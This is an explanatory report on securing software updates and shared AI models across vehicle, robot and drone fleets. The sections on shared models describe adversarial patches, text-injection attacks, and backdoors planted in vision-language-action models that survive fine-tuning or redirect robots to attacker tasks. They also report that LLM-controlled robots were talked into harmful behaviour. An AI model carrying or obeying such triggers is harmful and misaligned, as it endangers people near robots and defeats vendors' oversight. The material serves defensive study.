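A separate analysis, VicOne's *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes*, explains why the update program was easy to abuse. All units shared the same credentials for the message server, and one unsigned command could reach the entire fleet. The program checked that a file had arrived undamaged but did not check for a maker's signature.

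How the attackers got into DoFun's system is less clear, and neither VicOne's nor Kaspersky's analysis establishes it. The flaws VicOne found would let an outsider send false commands, and the update program would have accepted files from any address. But Kaspersky's list of download addresses shows the malware under the same internet domain as DoFun's message server, which suggests that someone could place files in the company's own update storage, perhaps with a stolen login or an insider's help.

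The addresses contain dates from November 2024 to June 2026. If these are the files' upload dates, the operation ran for about 19 months before Kaspersky found it. DoFun later told Kaspersky it had fixed the problem.

Nobody has published the number of infected cars. DoFun claims to serve more than 30 million vehicle owners, according to Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* (2026), but there is no evidence that the malware reached most of them.

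The attackers were after money. Their software generated false ad views and turned the head units into proxies, which paying customers can use to make their internet traffic appear to come from someone else. Kaspersky attributes the operation with high confidence to MoYu Group, which has links to BADBOX, a criminal network of infected Android devices. Kaspersky calls it the first documented malware with an infection chain made for head units. VicOne notes that a March 2025 report had already found in-car systems among more than a million devices in the BADBOX network.

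The attackers redirected the cars' dashboard computers, but neither Kaspersky nor VicOne reports any effect on steering or brakes. Such computers can control some vehicle functions, though, and the malware could download and run any code its operators chose. How much harm they could have done would depend on how well each car separates its dashboard computer from its driving controls.

### How close this comes to redirecting a fleet

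No public case shows an intruder moving thousands of robots at once. The clearest demonstration of physical control is the Yarbo test, in which a researcher moved a heavy machine near a person on another continent. Azdoufal's test with his friend showed that the Romo could also be driven remotely, although a vacuum can do much less harm. Researchers showed that they could control a few Unitree robots of their own. The evidence for Hookii and Universal Robots shows access that could lead to physical control, but does not show anyone moving a machine.

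This is only partly reassuring, because researchers had legal and ethical reasons to stop early, and someone who has moved one mower with a password that works on 11,000 learns little more by moving the rest. However, Makris was steering a single mower and could watch through its camera. Doing the same in 11,000 gardens would take thousands of operators, or software that could recognise what was in front of each mower and decide where to send it. An intruder would need neither to send a simple command such as "stop" or "switch on" to a whole fleet at once.

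The cases also provide little evidence about robotaxis. Using one password for every unit is an elementary mistake, and a company that runs driverless cars on public roads has more reason and more money to avoid it. None of these researchers tested Waymo's or Baidu's servers, so their findings don't show whether those servers have similar holes.

The lack of a known attack on moving vehicles does not mean that nobody could carry one out. MoYu Group's proxies earn money only while the cars seem to work normally, so the group had good reason not to interfere with the driving. Attackers in a war, who have already targeted firmware services for military drones, have less reason to hold back.

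## Does signing updates protect a fleet if the keys or the vendor are compromised?

Signing updates gives less protection against an intruder who steals the vendor's signing keys, and none against one who alters a file before the vendor signs it. Proper signing would still have made DoFun's and Unitree's update systems much harder to abuse. DoFun's update program installed files in cars without checking for a maker's signature, and Unitree's robots accept any file encrypted with a key that outsiders can work out.

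### What a signature proves

A car can't verify who used a signing key. It accepts a signed file as the vendor's because its designers assumed that only the vendor would ever hold the key.

Even the vendor's own signature shows only that the vendor approved a file, not that the file is safe. The people who sign it usually see its fingerprint, often a string of 64 characters, and can't tell from that whether the file is harmful. They rely on whoever wrote, compiled and tested the software.

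An attacker can get around signing by stealing the keys or by getting a harmful file to the vendor before it is signed. Uptane, the open standard for vehicle updates, deals mainly with stolen keys.

### How Uptane divides the power to sign

*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) presents a design built on The Update Framework, a security system for the repositories from which computers download software. The framework limits what an intruder can do with any one stolen key, but it doesn't try to prevent every break-in.

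Uptane's image repository holds the software files and signed lists of their names, sizes and fingerprints. People add files only every few weeks, so they can keep the most important keys offline, according to Uptane's deployment guidance. An offline key is one the repository's computers can't reach, such as one on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. Someone who breaks into the server can then delete files but can't sign new ones.

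The director repository must run automatically. Each time a car checks in, the director looks up the car's control units in a database and signs new instructions for that car, naming the file each unit should install. The signing keys stay online because a program must be able to use them at any hour, so an intruder who takes over the server can use them too.

Version 2.1.0 of the Uptane standard also divides the signing within each repository among four roles, each with its own keys. The targets role signs the list of files. The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, so that nobody can combine lists from different releases. The timestamp role signs a notice identifying the newest snapshot. The root role signs the list of keys that cars should accept, and can replace any of them after a theft. The root keys should stay offline in both repositories.

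A carmaker can let a supplier sign only its own files. A thief with a brake supplier's keys could then sign brake firmware but nothing for the engine. This limits which parts of a car the thief can reach but not how many cars, because every car with those brakes accepts firmware signed with the same keys.

Every signed list has an expiry date. The guidance suggests a year for the root role's list and about a day for the director's other lists. Without these dates, an attacker who controlled a car's connection could keep sending it an old list with a genuine signature, and the car would never detect that a repair existed. Expiry dates work only if the car has the correct time. The guidance advises against taking the time from GPS because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

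The lists also have version numbers, and a car rejects any list with a lower number than the one it already has. The release counter on an image works the same way.

In Uptane's full verification, the car's main computer checks the director's four lists when an update arrives. If they name a new file, it also checks the image repository's four lists and compares the two entries for that file. The car installs nothing unless the size and fingerprint match.

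Smaller control units may use partial verification, which checks only the director's list of files. Because these units don't process the root role's list, the carmaker can securely replace a stolen key on them only by installing a new image.

### When two of three key holders must sign

The root role can set a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign a list before cars accept it. Suppose a carmaker gives Anna, Ben and Carla each a signing key for its image list and sets the threshold at two. Anna and Ben can sign a list that contains new brake firmware while Carla is on holiday, and cars will accept it. If a thief copies Ben's key and signs a list that contains a harmful file, cars will reject it because it has only one valid signature. The holders of the root keys can then replace Ben's key.

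Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and that the thefts are independent. If one key were enough, the thief would succeed with a probability of 1 in 100. With a threshold of two out of three, writing *p* for 0.01, the probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. Requiring all three signatures would lower it to one in a million, but a single lost key would then block every repair to the fleet until the root role named a replacement.

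However, the thefts may not be independent. If one theft in ten has a common cause that exposes all three keys, such as a flaw in the security token all three people use, the thief's chance rises to about 1 in 800. Adding a fourth person with the same token would hardly reduce that chance, but giving Carla a different kind of token would reduce it.

Uptane's guidance suggests requiring five of eight signatures for the root role and three of four for the image list. For suppliers it suggests at least one of two, so that a supplier who loses a key can still sign. But a thief then needs only one of the two keys. If each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets a usable key is nearly 2%, compared with 1% for a supplier with a single key. The guidance recommends higher thresholds where more control units are at risk, so a supplier whose brakes are in every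 car of a fleet should require at least two signatures.

In the director repository, a signature threshold protects only the root role. The keys for the other three roles are kept online, so an intruder on the server can use all of them. Thresholds also don't help if someone alters a file before the signers receive it, because they would all sign it in good faith.

### What an attacker gains from each theft

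Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of the Uptane standard in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. They used software to search for message sequences that would break any of eight security properties, under nine assumptions about the attacker. Many searches produced either a mathematical proof that the property held or a working attack, but some produced neither. The analysis focused on the weakest units, those that use partial verification.

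The table combines their results with those of Kuppusamy and colleagues and with Uptane's guidance. It applies when the attacker can also intercept the car's connection to the servers.

| What the attacker controls | Units with full verification | Units with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| The director's online keys | Can install genuine files that don't work together, but no files of the attacker's own | Can install any software, if the attacker also has access to the car's internal network |
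| Image keys | Can sign a harmful file, but cars install it only if the director names it too | The same, because these units follow the director |
| Both sets of keys | Can install any software on the units those keys cover | Can install any software on the units those keys cover |
| Build system, without any keys | Can put harmful code into a file that the vendor then signs | Can put harmful code into a file that the vendor then signs |

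Genuine files can do damage in the wrong combination. For example, an attacker with the director keys could pair new brake firmware with old stability-control firmware in every car that checks in.

The guidance treats stolen image keys as more serious than the table suggests, warning that attackers could use them to run software of their choice. Which is right depends on how the director learns about new files. If staff enter each fingerprint into the director separately, the harmful file won't match. If the director copies new entries from the image repository automatically, it will pass the harmful file on to the fleet, and having two separate repositories will no longer protect against the theft.

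Lorch and colleagues proved that, within their model, an attacker who has stolen no keys cannot install their own software, even if they control all of the car's internal and external connections. That is good evidence that signing works against outsiders. But an attacker with the director keys and access to the internal network could install their own software on units that use partial verification. An earlier analysis had found such an attack only when the attacker also had the image keys.

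They also found that an attacker without any keys could hold back a repair by blocking the messages that tell the car the time and continuing to send old lists. The standard didn't clearly state that a car should stop the update if it can't confirm the time, so a car might keep using the last time it knew and accept expired lists. The paper reports six new weaknesses in all, and Uptane's standards body confirmed them and suggested changes.

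Recovering from a key theft can take much longer than sending an update. Once attackers may have changed a control unit, the carmaker can't be sure that it will install the repair it receives. The guidance therefore recommends updating the cars by hand, for example at a dealership, and this means every car if the carmaker's own image keys were stolen. A robotaxi company can do this at its depots, but a carmaker with two million cars would need 200 days if dealers could handle 10,000 cars a day.

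### Harmful updates with genuine signatures

Kuppusamy and colleagues did not address attacks on the build system in their design because other tools existed for that. The current Uptane standard still does not cover these attacks, or malware hidden inside a trusted package. Two attacks on ordinary computers show how large these gaps are.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the company's build system and installed a program that waited for the server to compile Orion, swapped one source file for an altered copy, and restored the original after the build. Developers who read the stored source code therefore saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered software and began sending it out in spring 2020.

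Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised SolarWinds update. Checking its signature would not have exposed the attack, because the update did come from SolarWinds. The intruders, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, then went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020, after the intruders had broken into its own network.

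In the ShadowHammer attack, which Kaspersky made public in March 2019, attackers altered the program that fetches updates for ASUS computers. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* that the attackers abused a valid certificate, the document that ties a signing key to its owner. ASUS's own servers distributed the altered program for several months in 2018.

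Kaspersky found the compromised ASUS Live Update software on the computers of more than 57,000 of its customers and estimated that over a million people had installed it. The harmful code targeted only about 600 specific machines and stayed inactive on the rest. An attacker could use the same method to target the cars of one city or one operator, and the code could also pass unnoticed through the first waves of a staged rollout.

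Uptane might have stopped ShadowHammer if the attackers had only one stolen key and access to a download server, but not if they had slipped a harmful file into ASUS's normal signing process. It also would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because SolarWinds itself would have approved the harmful file for both repositories.

### Checking how the file was made

Uptane's *Scudo* proposal combines Uptane with in-toto to add checks on the steps before signing. In-toto is an open framework in which each person or machine that works on the software signs a record of what went in and what came out. A signed policy names who may carry out each step. A checker rejects the file if a step is missing, if the wrong person carried it out, or if a step's input doesn't match the previous step's output. SolarWinds adopted in-toto during its recovery, according to a white paper from Uptane.

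Small control units can't check all these records. In *Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains*, Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos (2024) therefore have three separate servers check them and send signed summaries to the car. This works as long as at least one server has not been compromised. They tested the system on Toradex embedded devices, which they consider similar to car control units. The checks took an average of 1.33 seconds per image on the servers, and checking the summaries added 0.21 seconds on the device, so computing time is hardly a reason to skip the checks.

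Uptane's members accepted the Scudo proposal in March 2023 (DeLong and Sirish, 2023, *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution*). Scudo is still optional, and version 2.1.0 of the standard mentions it only as an addition that Uptane could formally recommend in the future.

Signed records can also be false. A hijacked build server signs its own record, so it can list the clean source code as its input and the altered image as its output. A checker that doesn't compile the code can't detect the mismatch.

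Reproducible builds close this gap. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because each contains the time of compilation. The Reproducible Builds project works to remove such differences, so that two parties compiling the same source code get exactly the same file. If Orion's builds had been reproducible and a second company had compiled the same code on its own machines, the fingerprint of that company's file would not have matched the fingerprint of the file from the hijacked server, and SolarWinds could have stopped the release.

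Carmakers can't easily check updates by rebuilding them from source, because suppliers often keep their source code private, as Kuppusamy and colleagues point out. The supplier or an independent laboratory would have to do the second build. If both builders use the same tampered compiler, they will get the same harmful file. AI models are even harder to check this way, because repeating a training run costs about as much as the original and rarely gives exactly the same weights.

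A vendor can also publish the fingerprint of every release in a public log that it can add to but not delete from. Cars would then refuse any file that isn't in the log. If the log arranges its entries as a tree of fingerprints, a car needs only 20 of them to verify that a release is among a million.

With such a log, attackers who had stolen ASUS's keys could not have sent out their program without leaving a public entry. ASUS might then have noticed a release it had never made, but only if someone was reading the log. The harmful Orion update would have looked normal in the log because it was an official release.

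Reproducible builds and logs confirm that a machine runs what the developers wrote. If the source code already contains harmful code, every independent build will contain it too, and the log will list the file as genuine. When the policy authorises an employee to write brake code, a harmful change from that employee passes every check on who performed each step. The same is true of an AI system that the vendor trusts to write its updates.

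Only testing and independent review can catch a malicious change made before an update is signed. A vendor can require someone outside the team to approve every change, so that an insider needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer. But these reviews seldom cover the third-party libraries in an update, and reviewers can miss a flaw disguised as an ordinary mistake.

In early 2024, a maintainer known as Jia Tan released two versions of xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, that contained hidden code. Tan had contributed useful work for about two years and was authorized to publish releases, so the signatures on both versions were genuine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code in March while investigating why logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long.

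### What the rules require

An Uptane presentation lists UN Regulations 155 and 156 and the draft of ISO 24089 as the rules on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates that Uptane's work should align with.

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a management system for cyber risks before it can get a new model approved. An authority certifies the system for up to three years at a time. The carmaker must manage risks from its suppliers, watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats it has to consider, including stolen keys, staff who abuse their access, and software manipulated before the update process begins, as happened at SolarWinds. The countermeasures in the annex are general, such as secure update procedures and good practice in storing keys.

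UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates against tampering. For each release, they must also identify the target vehicles, confirm that the update suits their configuration, assess whether it affects anything the authority has approved, and document that it passed its tests. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. A harmful update that installs correctly doesn't trigger that requirement.

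ISO 24089, a voluntary standard published in 2023, describes how to organise this work. It has requirements for the company, servers, vehicles and update packages, and also covers campaigns, which distribute an update to a chosen group of vehicles.

None of the three limits how many vehicles one release may reach at once. Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to know which vehicles an update is for, but that may be the whole fleet. A company with 20,000 cars can send one signed file to all of them in one night if its documents are in order. The Uptane standard sets no limit because it lets each carmaker decide how the director chooses images.

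The two UN regulations also don't cover many fleets. The European Union applies them to all new cars, but the United States doesn't use UN vehicle regulations, so they don't bind Waymo there. China has its own national standards for vehicle software. Neither regulation covers factory robots, robot mowers or drones.

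## What changes when every robot runs the same AI model?

Reviewers can read code, though they miss some faults. Nobody can check a robot's AI model that way, because it is a file of several billion weights. Robots that run the same file share whatever the model learned in training, including any flaws.

### From pooled recordings to one file

OpenVLA is an open vision-language-action model from 2024 that researchers often use in security experiments. It turns a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", into a movement. Its vision encoder condenses the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model combines the image with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into a command for the robot.

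For an arm with a gripper, the command consists of seven numbers, according to *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, and one opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA rounds each number to one of 256 values so that the language model can predict movements the same way it predicts words. Conventional control software then converts the command into motions that the joints can carry out, according to *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of robots that use large AI models. The control software can reject a movement the arm can't make, but it doesn't check whether the movement serves the user's purpose.

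The model's vision and language parts learn from text and pictures, which are plentiful. Recordings of robots are scarce because someone usually has to steer a robot through each task. Developers therefore pool recordings from many laboratories and types of robot. OpenVLA was trained on about 970,000 of them. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that BridgeData V2, a widely used collection, has 60,096 recordings from 24 environments.

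A robot maker can fine-tune the finished file, which means training it further on recordings of its own machine. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the vision encoder, projector and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that reads the robot's own joint positions. Two makers who start from the same file will therefore have different action heads but nearly identical vision and language components.

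Several companies offer such starting points. The US start-up Physical Intelligence published the weights of its model π0 in February 2025. A month later Nvidia released GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, and named Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Mentee Robotics and Neura Robotics among the companies with early access. Google DeepMind also gave Agility and Boston Dynamics access to one of its Gemini Robotics models that month.

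These companies build quite different machines, so makers of different hardware may well start from the same model. But a company with early access to a model may not sell robots that run it. Makers seldom disclose which models their products run, so it is unclear how many robots in commercial use in 2026 share a model.

### The same mistake in every copy

Waymo's recalls showed that thousands of cars can share one driving error. Robot models have similar weaknesses, which depend more on the task than on the individual robot. As a baseline for their attack, Zhou and colleagues ran the unaltered SpatialVLA model on a simulated arm. It put an eggplant into a basket every time, but it put a spoon on a towel in only 16.7% of attempts, a carrot on a plate in 25%, and one block on another in 29.2%.

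These figures give a rough estimate of how often two copies would fail together. If a warehouse gave two robots the same task, chosen at random from these four, each robot would fail 57% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 33% of the time. But both robots always succeed with the eggplant and usually fail with the spoon, so they would fail together 44% of the time. The overlap would probably be larger if the objects also lay in exactly the same places, because the two cameras would then capture nearly the same image.

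Some shared mistakes come from shortcuts in the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a multi-year study of hidden faults in AI models by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass because its training pictures showed them together. Similarly, a robot model might learn to recognise a tool partly by the workbench under it. Every copy would then have trouble if a customer replaced the benches. An attacker who discovered such a shortcut could also exploit it without tampering with the model (Reese et al., 2026).

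### One deceptive image for many robots

An attacker can also design an input that makes a model fail. Lu and colleagues used only OpenVLA models to design a square pattern, or patch, that covers about 5% of the camera image. They then tested it on other models in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of robot-arm tasks. Each model attempted 400 tasks with the patch in view.

| Model under attack | Relation to the model used to design the patch | Tasks completed without the patch | Tasks completed with the patch |
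|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | The same model | 76.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four task groups | Fine-tuned relative | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four versions trained on one group each | Fine-tuned relatives | 97% | 43.5% |
| π0 | Separately developed | 92% | 86% |

A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, so most of the damage came from the designed pattern rather than the blocked view. Fine-tuning gave partial protection at best. The designed patch almost disabled one relative of OpenVLA and cut the success rates of the others by more than half, although its designers had no access to the weights of any of these models.

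The patch barely affected π0. Lu and colleagues present this as evidence that their patch transfers even to a very different model, and it did harm π0 more than older patches did. But a fleet that still completes 86% of its tasks hasn't suffered a common failure. Both models use Google's SigLIP vision encoder, so sharing one component was evidently not enough for the patch to work well on both.

All these results come from simulation. Lu and colleagues call some of their tests "physical" because they designed the patch on a model trained with real-robot recordings, but those success rates also come from the simulator. The patch was weaker in these tests, where the related model trained on all four task groups still completed 40.25% of its tasks.

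The success of text attacks also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues added misleading text to the robot's instruction, the attack worked in 79% of trials on OpenVLA, in 7% on SpatialVLA, and in none on π0-fast, a version of π0.

An adversarial patch has to be in front of a robot's camera, so an attacker would have to put copies wherever the robots work, perhaps by printing it on the packaging of a common product. Such a patch also only makes robots fail. Text instructions could cause harmful behaviour, and whoever controls a backend can send the same text to every robot at once. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers talked robots controlled by language models into harmful behaviour. The robots included a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled vehicle, and a Unitree Go2, a robot dog, so the weakness was not specific to one maker's hardware.

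### A backdoor in every copy

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model performs normally. A backdoor is a kind of dormant payload, which is harmful code or trained behaviour that stays inactive until a date, signal or situation triggers it.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in a shared base model would still work after a buyer fine-tuned the model. They trained three robot models to fail whenever a certain object, such as a blue mug, was in view, then fine-tuned each one on clean recordings, as a buyer would. In simulation, the backdoor still worked in 91% of cases on average, after correcting for tasks a clean model would have failed anyway. An older backdoor method, BadVLA, scored only 38.8% on the same measure after the same fine-tuning.

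The backdoor survived because it was in the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. Moving it to the parts that change most cut its score on OpenVLA from 95.3% to 10.8%. So the general vision and language features that make a shared model useful to many makers are also the best place to hide a backdoor from all of them.

They repeated the test on a real Franka Research 3 arm with three tabletop tasks, and the backdoor scored 79.8%. The clean model completed only 29.3% of these tasks. With the backdoor, the arm completed 28.3% when the mug was out of view and about 5% when it was in view. The effect is clear, but a robot that fails seven times in ten isn't ready for customers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a backdoor would behave in a reliable product. A backdoor is also easy to miss in a robot that fails this often, because nobody would investigate one more failure.

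Li and colleagues went further than sabotage, in which a robot fails on cue. They trained robot models to carry out a task the attacker chose, which is redirection on a small scale. They altered 4% of the training recordings so that the models would perform a different sequence of movements when a particular object was in view and the instruction contained a particular phrase. In one test on a real Franka arm, the hidden task was to pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it in the bin.

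In simulation, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's sequence in 75% of trials, SpatialVLA in 52% and π0-fast in 48%. On the real arm, which ran π0-fast, the rate was 50%. The rates were lower in LIBERO's group of long tasks, at 19% for OpenVLA, 21% for SpatialVLA and 44% for π0-fast.

Zhou and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive the buyer's training, but theirs only made the robot fail. The backdoor that Li and colleagues built could give a robot a new task, but they planted it in the same training that produced the final model, so it didn't have to survive any later training. It is still unknown whether one backdoor could reliably survive the buyer's training and give a real robot a new task.

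The type of trigger determines how many robots it affects at once. A mug on a table triggers only the robots that can see it. A phrase could reach a whole fleet in a single message from the backend, although the backdoor that Li and colleagues built needed both the phrase and the object. An unwanted aim that arose in training without anyone planting it would also be in every copy, and might need no outside signal.

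### Why inspection finds so little

If a programmer hides an instruction to stop every robot on 1 June, the condition appears in the code, where a reviewer might notice it. A backdoor trained into a neural network is harder to spot because it is spread over many of the network's billions of weights, which also produce normal behaviour. Signing doesn't help either, because the backdoor is already in the file when the vendor signs it.

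Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trigger that the testers never thought of. If the trigger object appears in one scene out of 100,000, a vendor that tests 10,000 scenes has about a one in ten chance of including it at all. Even then, the vendor would see only one failed task.

Specialised methods do better. According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI programme produced two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

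Even so, Reese and colleagues describe finding triggers in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also found that a method developed for images often fails on text. Vision-language-action models take both images and text as input.

Newer tests on language models are more encouraging. A Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). However, these backdoors all produced a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter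 of the time.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. But the models were SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and SmolLM2-360M, with 360 million weights, is about a twentieth the size of OpenVLA. When Khilar trained models to evade the method, it no longer ranked the trigger first overall, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

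Another method can identify the kind of prompt that triggers a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests it on a language model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The method ranked prompts about deployment as the most suspicious, but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would therefore know what kind of prompt to investigate but would still have no proof of a backdoor.

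It may be easier to catch a backdoor at the moment it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports that simple detectors reading a language model's internal signals almost perfectly distinguished normal cases from those where a planted backdoor was about to act. The researchers built these models for the experiment, though, and a robot's detector would need to work within a fraction of a second, before the arm moves.

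A vendor that finds a backdoor can't be sure of removing it. Specialised training has weakened backdoors in some language models without the trainers knowing the trigger, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Zhou and colleagues tried to defend their robot models by compressing the camera images, adding noise to them, and resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules, but the backdoor's score never fell below 87%.

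### Would models from different makers make different mistakes?

Using models from several developers may not solve the problem of a shared model, because different models can make the same mistakes. The best evidence on this comes from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

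Two models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But accurate models also made more similar errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it harder to have both safety and diversity, because a robot company would naturally choose from the best models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a vote among language models can add little. When several of the 15 models tested got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

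Some of the errors that models share come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this when comparing 38 models on ten tests. On its scale, 0 means no more shared errors than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. The study measured how different two models are by compressing their written answers together to see how much they had in common. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086, so the most different pairs shared about half as many excess errors, but still more than chance. When pairs were compared by the meaning of their answers instead, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. A company that chooses a second model because its answers look different may therefore not get one that fails separately.

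These figures don't carry over directly to robots. A model choosing among four answers can be wrong in only three ways, but an arm can fail to pick up a spoon in countless ways, so two arms may fail at the same moment in different ways. For safety, though, it often matters more that both failed. Robot models also increasingly learn from the same pooled recordings, which is another reason they may fail in the same situations.

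Models from different developers share many ordinary mistakes, but the attack patch designed on OpenVLA had little effect on π0. A second model may therefore protect a fleet better against a crafted input than against an unusual situation that is hard for every model. It should also help against a backdoor planted in one developer's model file, unless the attacker tampered with training recordings that both developers used.

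### Tested more and repaired once

A developer that supplies a shared model to many robot makers can spend more on testing than any of them could alone, and can correct a fault for all of them at once. A large fleet also finds rare faults sooner. If a model fails dangerously in one task out of a million, 10,000 robots that each perform 100 tasks a day will run into the fault about once a day. A fleet of 100 robots would take over three months on average, and its maker might mistake the failure for a fluke. For accidental errors, sharing a model probably lowers the total number of failures, but it makes the remaining ones coincide.

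Ordinary use is much less likely to expose a backdoor than a fault that occurs by chance, because an attacker will choose a trigger that rarely comes up in normal operation. More robots and more hours of use are therefore little evidence that a model has no backdoor, and a backdoor may go unnoticed until the attacker triggers it on every robot.

The repair may not reach every robot at once either. If one company owns both the model and the fleet, as with robotaxis, it can send a corrected file to every vehicle. If several robot makers have fine-tuned the same base model, the experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in the base passes easily into every maker's version, but correcting the base doesn't change the files already shipped. Each maker has to fine-tune the corrected model, test it on its own hardware and send it out. Robots whose makers are slow or have gone out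 of business keep the old version.

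## How uniform are military drone fleets, and how are they updated?

Armies publish little about the software in their drones, so the clearest wartime example comes from volunteers. Russian Hackers for the Front modifies the firmware of civilian drones from DJI, which also makes the Romo vacuums, and distributes the result, named "1001", to Russians fighting in Ukraine. The group claimed to have converted about 200,000 drones by March 2025, and four months later someone broke into its servers.

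### One firmware from 400 service centres

DJI has stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine, so both armies usually get its drones through third parties and reprogram them, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. DJI's own firmware limits how high and how far a drone may fly, keeps it out of restricted zones and broadcasts an identity signal that detection equipment can pick up. The Russian firmware "1001" removes these limits and the signal, according to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*. It also lets a drone fly without GPS, which helps against fake satellite signals. The first version was for the Mavic 3, a small quadcopter, and its developers later adapted it to other models. Once 1001 is installed, nobody can restore the original firmware.

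Anyone who wants the "1001" firmware has to take their drone to a service centre, where staff install it from a laptop, called a terminal, that the group supplies. The terminals get new versions from the group's server. By August 2024 there were more than 400 centres, some in Russian regions and some close to the front line. Shakirov thinks the group chose this system to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, although a version may have leaked.

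Updates therefore travel over the internet only as far as the laptop. An intruder on the server could reach every terminal within minutes, but could reach a drone only when someone connected it to a terminal. The group claimed 100,000 conversions by mid-August 2024 and 200,000 by 2 March 2025, which is about 500 a day, or one or two per centre. At that rate, a harmful version that went unnoticed for a week would have reached about 3,500 newly converted drones, plus any older ones that came back for the latest release. Drones already at the front would have kept their old software.

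Nobody can check these totals. The analyst Sam Bendett has questioned them, while Shakirov finds them plausible given the number of centres. The totals also include every drone the group has converted, even those since shot down or lost, so the number in use on any one day must be much smaller.

### What the attacks interrupted

In early July 2025 the intruders displayed a false message on the terminals and then switched off the servers. The group told its service centres to stop using the terminals in case the attackers still had access to them. Shakirov estimated that each day of the pause would delay 500 to 560 drones. Other conversion software exists, so the supply did not stop entirely. Although the attackers did not tamper with any drones, they slowed conversion across Russia, partly because the group shut down its own network as a precaution.

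The developers first called the risk of tampered firmware extremely low. They then checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and said that nothing had changed. This is weak evidence, because the developers had an incentive to reassure their users and the check covered only a week, whereas the altered ASUS program of 2018 went unnoticed for months. The attackers' behaviour is a better reason to believe the developers. Attackers who had hidden a backdoor in the firmware would have wanted the terminals to keep installing it, and a strange message on every screen was bound to make people stop. But the attackers may have wanted Russian soldiers to distrust their drones, and the message would have served that purpose with or without a backdoor.

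Ukraine's military intelligence agency (GUR or HUR) had claimed a similar success in February 2024, against software that Russians install on DJI drones for combat. UNN's *Ukrainian hackers "hacked" the Russian program for controlling drones* (2024) dates the failure to 8 February. According to Babel's *GUR announced a cyber attack on the Russians*, the agency said it had shut down the servers, after which the software treated its Russian users as "foreign" and locked them out. Kyiv Post reports that operators could no longer configure their controllers, stream video to command posts or fly drones from a computer. The agency thought that flying them by remote control was probably impossible too, and that the Russians were switching to a manual mode.

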